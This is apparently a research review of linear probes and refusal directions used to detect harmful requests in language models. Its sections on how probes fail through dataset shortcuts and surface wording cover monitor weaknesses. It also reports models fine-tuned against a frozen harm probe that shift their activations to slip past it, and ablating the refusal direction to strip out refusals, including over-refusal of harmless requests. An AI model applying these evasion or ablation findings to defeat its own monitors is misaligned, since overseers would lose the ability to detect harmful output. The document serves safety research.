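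Public copies of the two datasets suggest that the pattern can also be reversed. In those copies, AdvBench prompts have no final full stop, while instructions in the version of Alpaca published as *alpaca cleaned* end in a full stop or a question mark. A probe trained on the two sets can exploit the difference in either direction, but the direction affects what a test on new data shows. In Llorente-Saguer's copies, the prompts in the two unseen harm benchmarks had no final punctuation. If AdvBench also lacks it and Alpaca has it, a probe that detected only a missing full stop would do very well at separating both benchmarks from Alpaca. Good transfer between harm benchmarks is therefore weak evidence until someone has removed the conventions they share. Stripping punctuation removes one of them, but a shared habit of phrasing requests as commands would remain.

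A more general check is to train a probe on the activations of an untrained model. A model with random weights has no concept of harm, but it still assigns each token its own vector, and its layers pass on mixtures of those vectors. The average activation therefore differs between two sets of prompts that use different words, and the probe can tell the sets apart by what amounts roughly to counting words.

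Maruyama and Pace ran this check on 39 published checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The checkpoints ranged from the start of training to the finished chat model. For each one, they computed the difference between the mean layer 15 activations on Alpaca prompts and on each of seven harm categories from BeaverTails. On test prompts from the same sources, the resulting probes had an AUROC of about 0.9 even near random initialisation. A researcher who probed only the finished model would see a similar figure and might credit it to what the model had learned about harm.

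A language model then rewrote the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. At early checkpoints, the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. An untrained model can't recognise a paraphrase, so the rewritten prompts in those two categories must still have contained some surface cue.

Maruyama and Pace also used Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts to test whether the harmful originals scored higher than their harmless versions. Against the cleaned versions, AUROC was near chance at initialisation (about 0.5 to 0.7 in an earlier draft of their paper) and rose with training, more steadily than on the other test sets. Against the paraphrased versions, high AUROCs reappeared early in training because paraphrasing had given the harmless prompts a style of their own. This supports the doubt about the paraphrasing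 study, since rephrasing can itself give a probe something new to detect.

The rise on the cleaned prompts is some of the better evidence that training adds information beyond form. It is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that probes flag most cleaned prompts, because the originals and the cleaned versions can both score above the threshold, with the originals higher. But the added information need not be a concept of harm. A trained model represents related words in similar ways, so a direction learned from one set of alarming words could respond to others that weren't in the labelled data.

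### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Testing a probe on only one or two new datasets can mislead if those datasets are unusual. Fomin tested more systematically, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, each labelled "malicious" or "benign". Besides harmful requests, "malicious" covers attempts to get round a model's refusals, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model processes. Fomin trained a probe on every dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset, a method called leave-one-dataset-out.

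In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. This fell to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The best threshold also varied between datasets, from a predicted probability of 0.01 to 0.73, so part of any collapse at a fixed threshold is a calibration problem, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell too.

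A probe may well match its labels by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% by guessing. Six of the datasets in the held-out tests contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising any of these is enough to determine the label.

Fomin looked for the shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature j, the study compares its weight in the full classifier, w(j), with its weight when dataset i is missing, w(j, without i):

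retention of j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w(j, without i) / w(j)

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier but only 0.1 once one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.05, and most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which made 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B shortcuts. Stricter or looser cut-offs would give between 7 and 28.

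Removing all 14 shortcut features changed the AUROC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points. Fomin concludes that other features made up for them and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In another experiment, removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best predicted the dataset lowered the probe's accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. If the 16 predictive directions carried only irrelevant information, the probe should have generalised better without them, so information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information that helps on new data. This is plausible because the datasets differ in the kinds of attack they contain as well as in style.

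Some of the gap could also come from the labels. One of the datasets counts attempts to get politically biased answers as malicious, and a probe trained on the others may never have seen such requests labeled that way. Detection also depends on which kinds of harm the training data covers. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, so that no set of plain harmful requests remained in training, detection on the two fell from 71% to 45%. A probe can fail on a new dataset because it learned a shortcut, because the new dataset follows another policy, or because it contains a kind of harm that was missing from training, and the drop in AUROC alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

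### What a text-only baseline can prove

A text-only baseline is an easy way to find out how much of a probe's success wording could explain. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses one for probes on XSTest. It trains the same kind of classifier, logistic regression, on the same data splits, but replaces the activations with word counts that give rare words more weight (TF-IDF). It also tries word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The character sequences worked best, and that classifier became the baseline for the probes, which matters because a probe can look impressive beside a weak baseline.

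A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the label that the text lacks. In principle, a sufficiently powerful text classifier could therefore match any probe. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, Llama Guard, which reads only text, detected 97.4% of the direct harmful requests in Fomin's data, against 63.9% for the probe. But Llama Guard is a language model trained for this task, so its success doesn't show that harmful requests are recognisable by vocabulary. A tie between a probe and a text baseline is informative about shortcuts only if the baseline is too simple to do more than count words or characters.

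If a classifier that sees only the wording scores as well as the probe, the activations weren't needed to reproduce those labels on that data. Word counts alone can predict harm-related labels well. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word-count classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on attempts to get round a model's safeguards. On sentiment, where "not bad" means something good, they reached only 0.83, against 0.97 for a probe transferred between models. But equal scores don't show that two classifiers rely on the same cues, because two classifiers that are each 95% accurate could make their mistakes on entirely different prompts.

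A tie also doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models they probed whether each prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in every dataset. These datasets included HarmBench and AdvBench, where probes on the same models had missed most of the prompts. It is therefore hard to blame the probes' failure on the models' inability to recognize malicious prompts. But the models' answers don't prove that they have a concept of harm, because the datasets contain many blunt requests that a model could classify correctly from their vocabulary.

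Asking the model to classify a request may also change what its activations contain. David and Fomin added a short classification instruction after the user's message and read the activation at the end of the instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on HarmBench rose from about 0.81 to 0.91. Averaged over nine datasets, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped almost as much as "malicious" and "benign". They don't claim that the probe reads true harmfulness, but their result suggests that a probe on the request alone can miss information that becomes easier to read once the model is told to classify.

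If the probe beats the word-based baseline, some information is easier to read from the activations than from the words. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best word-based classifier for high-stakes conversations did significantly worse than a probe on new datasets. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model's decisions about whether to intervene, found only a modest gap before the model had reasoned about its decision and a much larger one afterwards. The model had evidently added information that was hard to recover from the prompt.

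Even a large gap between a probe and a word-count classifier doesn't show what the probe uses beyond word counts. It could be a judgment of harm, the topic, the tone, or just knowledge of synonyms that a word counter would need more examples to learn. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count classifier's AUROC on toxicity was 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000, so if a probe beat it at 500, part of that lead might come from the shortage of labels.

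A more decisive test needs prompts whose wording doesn't predict the label, so that the text-only baseline does no better than chance. Researchers can vary how explicit a request is while keeping its intent fixed, or pair harmful requests with legitimate ones about the same material, as *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) does.

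## Can a probe tell harmful requests from legitimate work on the same topic?

Much legitimate work involves the same material as harmful requests. Banks study the messages that fraudsters send, and moderators sort threats by severity. A monitor that flagged everything on these topics would be useless to these people, even if it separated AdvBench from ordinary instructions well. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes trained on broad data like this can tell harmful requests from legitimate work on the same topic.

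### What the text of a request leaves out

Schwarz writes the correct label H as a function of three things:

H = h(T, I, C)

A probe has access to the user's intent and the context, such as whether the user has authorisation, only as far as the text of the request conveys them.

Suppose 1,000 people send a model exactly the same request for a fake invoice email, 900 to train their staff and 100 to commit fraud. The activations are the same each time, so the probe gives all 1,000 the same score. A filter that uses only this score must either block the 900 legitimate users or let the 100 fraudsters through, and better training data wouldn't change that. Users can state their authorisation in the request, which moves it from C to T, but they can also lie about it. Schwarz suggests that safety systems should use authenticated evidence of authorisation and role directly, and shouldn't let a probe's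 score override it.

The experiments set this problem aside. Schwarz labelled each request as written, counted authorisation only if the request mentioned it, and did not force a label on requests whose purpose or likely effect was unclear. Missing context is therefore a poor explanation for a probe's failures on the remaining requests.

### The 450 pairs

Each pair consists of a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, phrased as similarly as possible. Schwarz withholds the requests, but one request might ask for a message that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords, and the other for an analysis of such a message so that the bank can warn its customers. A request counts as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone cause harm. It doesn't count as harmful just because it uses dangerous vocabulary or contains harmful material that the user only wants to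 analyse, translate or moderate.

Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one. The main set has 70 pairs, seven in each of ten categories. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote two candidates for each of the 70 pairs, and Schwarz accepted 132 of the 140 candidates without consulting any probe results. Three other sets have 43, 120 and 217 pairs.

No second person labelled the pairs. As a partial substitute, Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol label each of the 900 requests separately, and its labels matched the originals for 94.2% of them. Leaving out the pairs with conflicting labels changed the AUROCs by at most 0.023. When given both requests in a pair, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 92.9% of pairs as sharing a topic but only 72.1% as sharing a form of request. A probe could therefore separate some pairs by the form of the requests.

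Schwarz tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were versions that other developers had altered to stop them refusing requests. For each model, Schwarz trained a difference-of-means probe on broad data, with AdvBench as the source of harmful requests, and set the threshold so that about 95% of such requests would score above it. Schwarz then used the same probe and threshold on the matched pairs.

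| Model | AUROC on broad data | AUROC on the 70 pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests detected | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

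The probes still detected 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. On the three other sets, they blocked 47% to 100%.

At the same thresholds, these probes flagged at most 3 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, whereas Wang and colleagues' last-layer probes had flagged 40% or more. A developer who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have thought Schwarz's probes were safe to use. The probes probably raised fewer false alarms on XSTest than on Schwarz's pairs because XSTest prompts, such as the one about a Python process, use an alarming word for a harmless topic, while the harmless prompts in Schwarz's pairs are about the same topics as their harmful partners, such as fraud or weapons.

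### The right order, but no usable threshold

In 83% to 93% of the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its partner. It may seem odd that a probe can do this and still block nearly everything. Suppose that a request's score is t + 2H, where t depends on the topic and H is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one:

| Topic | t | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
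| Exam cheating | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Email fraud | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Weapons | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The harmful request scores higher in every pair, because t cancels out when the two scores are compared. But the harmless question about weapons scores higher than the harmful ones about cheating and fraud. A threshold of 2 catches all three harmful requests but also blocks two of the three harmless ones. A threshold of 8 blocks no harmless requests but catches only one of the harmful ones. No threshold brings the average of the two error rates below one third, and the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. A monitor scores one request at a time, so it can't use the correct ordering within pairs.

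The real scores look much like this. Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others. The average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing, so a badly placed threshold was only part of the problem.

Schwarz also swapped the harmless partners among pairs in the same category. On Llama, the share of pairs in the right order fell from 83% to 71%, which is about the same as the AUROC across all the pairs. This suggests that t depends mostly on the particular subject and wording that two partners share, and much less on their broad category. On Qwen 2.5 32B the share fell less, from 93% to 88%, and chance could just barely explain the drop.

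More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data (logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network) blocked only 0% to 21% of the harmless partners, but they detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Logistic regression improved the ranking, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89.

### Training on matched labels

These failures could mean that the activations don't contain the distinction between the partners, or that they contain it but training on the broad labels didn't require the probe to use it. To find out which, Schwarz trained classifiers on the pairs themselves in the three smaller models, keeping both partners of each pair together in either the training or the test data.

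Logistic regression then reached an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.995, with an average error of 4% to 9%. It trained on at most about 60 pairs in each round. Classifiers trained on the main set also did well on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 for logistic regression.

The activations contained the information needed to tell harmful requests from legitimate work on the same topic, but training on the broad labels had not produced a probe that used it. When nearly all the harmful examples are about crime and nearly all the harmless ones are about everyday tasks, a probe that measures the topic fits the labels as well as one that measures what the user wants done. With matched pairs, a probe can't fit the labels by measuring the topic. The presence of this information in the activations is probably the study's most useful result, because it means that a probe's failure on legitimate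 work is weak evidence about what the model represents.

The training data may not explain all of the improvement, because the classifiers also used different activations. Those trained on pairs used the activation at the last token of the user's request, while those trained on broad data used activations pooled over many tokens.

Training on pairs may not be necessary. In another experiment on the same three models, Schwarz fitted a difference of means with a covariance correction to 3,008 reviewed requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. It ordered all 70 pairs correctly, with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974. At a threshold set on separate requests from the same collection, it detected 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 16% to 26% of their harmless partners. That is far fewer than 69 of 70, but still too many for most uses. On the other sets, it detected 81% to 91% of harmful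 requests and blocked 5% to 14% of harmless ones. These figures may be optimistic, because Schwarz picked the method after seeing how well it ranked the pairs. The training data, pooling and prompt format also changed at the same time, so it's unclear which of them helped.

### Can word counts make the same distinction?

A classifier that counts words had an AUROC of 0.976 on the broad data but only 0.535 on the 70 pairs. The activation probes scored 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs, so they had learned something from the broad data, beyond vocabulary, that also applies to the pairs.

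But when Schwarz trained the word counter on the pairs, its AUROC rose to 0.955. The wording must still predict many of the labels, perhaps because harmless partners more often contain verbs such as "analyse" or "classify". Schwarz also found that adding predictions from the activations to predictions from the text gave no measurable gain in any of the three models. The success of matched training therefore shows that a linear classifier can recover the distinction from the activations, but not that the classifier relies on the model's own judgment of harm.

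Schwarz found better evidence that a model can make that judgment. Schwarz gave Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of another 151 pairs, once in each order, and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly 295 times out of 302. A probe trained on broad data from the same model ranked 132 of the 151 pairs correctly. The model had the advantage of seeing both requests together, but its accuracy makes it unlikely that the probe erred because the model couldn't tell the requests apart.

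Matching safe and unsafe prompts on one feature doesn't stop a probe from relying on another. XSTest uses the same alarming words in both kinds of prompt, so those words do little to help a probe trained on it tell them apart. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that such probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on groups of XSTest prompts left out of training. But the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench that sound harmful, and on one of the models their lead over the text-only classifier shrank to 0.03.

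### Matched replies and expert conversations

When the labels apply to replies, researchers can also control for topic by pairing a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) did this in three of its four test sets for replies that could injure someone who followed them. A probe that recognised only the topic would score at chance on those three. Probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, trained and tested on data of the same kind, averaged an AUROC of at least 0.984 over the four sets. They must therefore have scored at least about 0.94 on each set, so topic can't explain the result. The probes might partly be detecting refusals, since one of the paired sets is called "Refusal" and its harmless replies may just decline the request.

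Checkervarty mainly studied how much training data a probe needs. For harmful replies, about 80 synthetic examples brought the probes on Gemma to within a few hundredths of their best AUROC, if the examples covered the kinds of conversation in the test. Probes trained on only one kind did worse on the others, with a typical AUROC of 0.86 on synthetic conversations and 0.75 on real ones. If this holds for requests too, developers would need relatively few matched examples, but would have to collect them for each kind of work they want to protect.

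Probes can mistake legitimate work for harmful requests mainly for reasons other than their labels. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines probes that monitor long exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics as the model writes. Earlier probes had raised false alarms on harmless expert discussions even though their training data included plenty of benign material from the same fields. He, Sel and colleagues attribute this to how the probes combine scores across tokens. The probes give most of the weight to the few highest scores, so a couple of technical terms can decide the result for a whole exchange, even though exchanges average about 3,000 tokens.

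He and colleagues instead average the scores over windows of 16 tokens and then take the mean of the eight highest windows, so that one isolated spike has less influence. For harmless exchanges, the training also penalises scores that vary widely among the suspicious windows. They report a gain of about 36% in the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate over earlier probes that also work while the model is writing. Since the labels stayed the same, the gain must come from how the probe combines its evidence. This makes the change of token position in Schwarz's comparison harder to dismiss.

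### When the activations move and the threshold doesn't

A probe's fixed boundary can also fail to separate harmful from harmless text even when their activations still differ. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows this by training models against a harm probe. The experiments use instruction-tuned models that comply with harmful requests because their ability to refuse was removed or they never had it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same work, which used Mistral 7B and an altered Llama 3 8B.

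The researchers trained a linear probe on replies labelled harmful or safe in BeaverTails. The models then wrote their own replies, and training adjusted their weights to lower the probe's score z on each token. The penalty was max(0, 1 + z), which is zero when z is −1 or lower, on the harmless side of the boundary at z = 0. A second penalty kept the models' answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

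A model can reduce the first penalty by writing less harmful replies, or by shifting its activations while writing much the same thing. When the researchers kept the probe frozen, the models mostly did the latter. The penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the replies, which another language model rated on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40.

The scores of harmful and harmless replies had fallen together, so the frozen probe classified both as harmless. The researchers then trained new linear probes on the fine-tuned models, and these could still tell the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama and 0.88 on Mistral, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 before the fine-tuning.

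Because the shift was similar for both classes, a lower threshold should have restored much of the old probe's detection. Lowering the threshold wouldn't work on Schwarz's pairs, because the offset differs between pairs. The shift also seems to result from training against the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that ordinary instruction tuning and distillation rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of a probe trained on the original model fell by no more than 0.011 on XSTest.

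When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the models complied with harmful requests substantially less often. Explicit refusals still made up at most 1% of the replies to harmful requests in the selected versions. Instead, the models often reinterpreted the request as something innocent or produced disrupted text. New probes could still separate harmful from harmless replies, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90.

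*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also shows a new probe's token-by-token scores for one of these innocent replies, a recipe the model gave instead of instructions for an explosive. The average score was low, but the highest scores fell on the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable in the model, but a probe that had only learned to react to the word would have produced the same pattern.

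## What does the refusal direction represent?

The probe that Schwarz trained on broad data was a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers who study refusal calculate the same difference, but use it to control a model's behaviour rather than to classify requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found one direction in each model that governed refusal. Removing it from the activations sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset.

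They called this the refusal direction. Its effect was fairly specific. Removing it barely changed most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### What the name rests on

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The two sets differ in harm, in whether the model refuses, and in wording, so a difference of means contains all three differences. Arditi and colleagues also filtered their validation and test prompts, dropping harmful ones that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This made harm and refusal coincide more closely.

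The justification for the name "refusal" therefore comes from a later step, not from the labels. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and every formatting token after the request, and chose the one that best controlled refusal without disturbing other behaviour. If they had chosen the candidate that best separated the two sets of prompts, they might have found a different direction and called it a harm direction.

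The chosen directions come from different stages of processing in different models. In nine of the 13 models, the best candidate was at the last template token, just before the reply. In three others, including both Llama 3 models, it was at the first formatting token after the request.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of these directions is unclear and that they could represent "harm" or "danger". One of their examples shows why steering doesn't settle this. With the refusal direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may have made the model judge yoga to be harmful, or it may have made the model refuse and then give the reason that usually follows a refusal.

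A third possibility is that the refusal direction represents wording. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) built a direction only from the effect of adding alarming words unrelated to the request. They could use it to raise and lower refusal in all eight models they tested, so a direction can control refusal even if it wasn't built from requests with different aims. But in the one model where they checked, the model treated the added word as part of the request in most refusals, so it may have misread what the user wanted.

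### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many directions can do the same job. They searched for directions by their effect on the model's replies instead of averaging activations. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

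where the b's are at right angles to each other. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions controlled refusal. The effect became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

If more than one direction controls refusal, which request scores as worse can depend on which one a detector uses. Suppose b₁ and b₂ both control refusal, and two requests have activations of (3, 0) and (0, 3) along them. A detector that uses b₁ scores the first request 3 and the second 0, while one that uses b₂ scores the first 0 and the second 3.

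Perpendicular directions might still be parts of a single mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, because each layer transforms the activations non-linearly. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other equally present at every layer they examined. Several refusal directions approximately met this test, though each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect, which suggests that the directions capture different parts of refusal.

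None of this shows what each direction represents. The search used only the model's replies, so one direction might represent a judgment of harm and another a habit of apologising. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction towards the same target replies, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

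Chat models also decline requests that nobody would consider harmful, which helps to separate refusal from harm. For example, a user may ask for a summary of an attachment but forget to attach it, or ask a text-only model to paint a portrait.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of non-compliance in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Seven kinds concern safety or content policy. The other four come from CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that a model should not simply carry out, and cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat it as a person. For each kind, the researchers computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts of that kind and on 32 harmless prompts that it answered.

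They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also added each direction to the activations and tested the model on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones. Before steering, the model refused half of each. The results for Gemma-2-9B, at the highest strength they used, were:

| Source of the direction | Cosine with the WildGuardMix direction | Should-refuse prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
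|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, WildGuardMix | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Crime | 0.73 | 100% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 100% | 100% |
| Safety concerns, CoCoNot | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest | 0.63 | 98% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | 96% | 93% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 98% | 97% |
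| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | 100% | 97% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 92% | 94% |

The direction from incomplete requests is almost at right angles to the one from harmful requests, yet adding either makes Gemma refuse nearly everything. Sampling noise can't explain the low cosines, because directions from different samples of the same kind of request had cosines of about 0.95 or more with each other.

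The direction built from incomplete requests, without any harmful examples, still made the model refuse. This is good evidence that we can't conclude a direction represents harm just because it causes refusal.

The reverse test, removing the direction derived from harmful prompts, is more direct. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from WildGuardMix, Gemma stopped refusing 96% of the safety and content-policy prompts and 25% of the others. On Qwen-7B the shares were 92% and 76%. In a smaller test on Gemma, over half of the other refusals disappeared. If the direction carried only a judgment of harm, removing it should not affect refusals made for other reasons, such as a missing attachment. So the direction contributes to refusals that don't depend on harm, though some of those refusals also have other causes. These numbers depend on the classifier that identified refusals,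 which sometimes counted requests for clarification as refusals when human annotators disagreed about them.

The claim that all 11 directions give the same trade-off also needs some qualifying. At the highest strength, the model refuses nearly everything, so there is almost no trade-off left to compare. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 95% of the prompts it should refuse, both with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person and with the one from XSTest. But it refused 38% of harmless prompts with the first direction and 65% with the second. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strengths.

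Part of the similarity may come from how they built the directions. For every kind except XSTest, they subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the averages of the different kinds lie scattered at a distance s around a common centre, and that centre lies at a distance d from the harmless average. If the scatter is independent, the expected cosine between two directions is about

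d² / (d² + s²)

which is 0.5 when s equals d. Cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, which Joad and colleagues describe as typical, could therefore arise if the kinds had nothing in common except a difference from ordinary, answerable requests. Adding any of the directions would then push the model away from the state in which it simply answers.

A direction can also be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it. Adding the direction from the WildGuardMix category made Gemma refuse every test prompt, but removing that direction stopped only 1.8% of the model's refusals. The WildGuardMix direction with the large effect came from a different sample of prompts.

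The directions do affect the reasons a model gives for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction derived from requests that treat it as a person, all 25 refusals of harmful requests cited the model's own limitations. With the WildGuardMix direction, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The pattern was much weaker on Llama, where safety was the most common reason with either direction.

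Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller components, and found a core of features, about 5% of the total, common to all 11 kinds. When GPT-4 named these features from the prompts that activated them most, the names depended on the prompts it saw. One feature seemed to concern missing input when the prompts came from the mixed data, but malware and the exposure of private information when they came from the data about crime. If a researcher had looked only at harmful requests, the same feature would have looked like a harm detector.

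### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Over-refusal offers another way to separate the two, because the model refuses requests labelled harmless. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied it mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment. When they removed the shared refusal direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and the model still answered all the ordinary requests.

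In a further comparison, removing the direction reduced over-refusals less than refusals of harmful requests. Over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%. The activations for over-refused prompts lay among those for answered prompts on the same task, not near those for refused harmful prompts. In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task. The average difference between activations for over-refused and answered prompts had a cosine of 0.41 with the shared direction, far above chance but well below 1.

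Joad and colleagues made a similar comparison on Gemma and found a cosine of only about 0.10, or 0.39 when they used XSTest prompts as the reference. This comparison tests over-refusal better than their XSTest category in the table, which appears to contrast XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones.

The toy model with two coordinates shows what such cosines could mean. Suppose an over-refused request differs from an answered one only in the refusal plan. Let P be the difference in refusal plan between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, and J the difference in everything else, including judgment of harm, topic and wording. The cosine is then

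P / √(J² + P²)

J is about 2.2 times P at a cosine of 0.41 and about ten times P at 0.10. Most of the "refusal direction" would then be something other than a plan to refuse, even if the direction controls the replies through that plan.

But the assumption may be wrong. Maskey and colleagues argue that over-refusal has its own directions, which vary by task. Their evidence is limited, because all 48 over-refusals in the main data came from translation and sentiment analysis. Prompts for the same task also share a template, which by itself would place refused and answered prompts close together. A linear probe separated over-refusals from harmful refusals almost perfectly from the first layer, but the researchers attribute this early separation largely to differences in wording between the two sets.

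These results also depend on a labeling policy. Maskey and colleagues count any refusal of a benign task as over-refusal, no matter how harmful the text the user wants translated. A developer who considers some of these translations harmful would call those refusals correct. The model's activations might also encode a judgment of harm for those requests, even though they are labeled "harmless".

### Does persona come after refusal?

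A model can also represent a reason to refuse and still answer. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for this by steering Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona, using a direction derived from instructions to behave in a compliant or non-compliant way. On 313 harmful prompts, steering lowered Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. But only 42% of the steered replies counted as getting past refusal, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so the drop was due in large part to the model no longer working properly.

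The persona and refusal directions were only weakly opposed, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean exact opposites. When the researchers also added the refusal direction at an earlier layer than the persona direction, Llama still refused only 2.6% of the prompts. Adding it at later layers raised refusals to 43% or 66%, depending on how many layers they used. They conclude that the model first computes a refusal signal, and that its persona then determines whether the signal affects the reply.

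Zhong and Li's most striking result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Removing the persona direction restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But they removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undid the intervention. Removing it two layers later restored refusal to 86%, and four layers later to only 50%. Removing it two layers earlier did nothing, as expected, because the persona had not yet been added. The contrast between early and late refusal signals is more informative, although they suspect that the early addition also caused a separate kind of failure.

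If that order is right, the refusal direction is not the model's final decision either. The activations could contain a strong refusal signal at one layer and the model could still answer, so whether a detector catches the request could depend on which layer it reads.

### When a detector uses the refusal direction as its harm score

A direction's effect on replies doesn't determine what its score measures. In the table's cosines, the average difference between incomplete and answered requests is almost at right angles to the WildGuardMix direction, so incomplete requests would score only slightly higher along it. Adding that direction causes every kind of refusal, but its score would miss many refusals unrelated to harm.

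A developer also can't assume that the refusal direction detects harm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a test of a refusal direction with a threshold set for 1% false alarms on harmless prompts. In one set of requests, the direction flagged 94% of those the model refused and 27% of those it answered. The score in that set varied with whether the model refused, which a fixed harm label can't explain.

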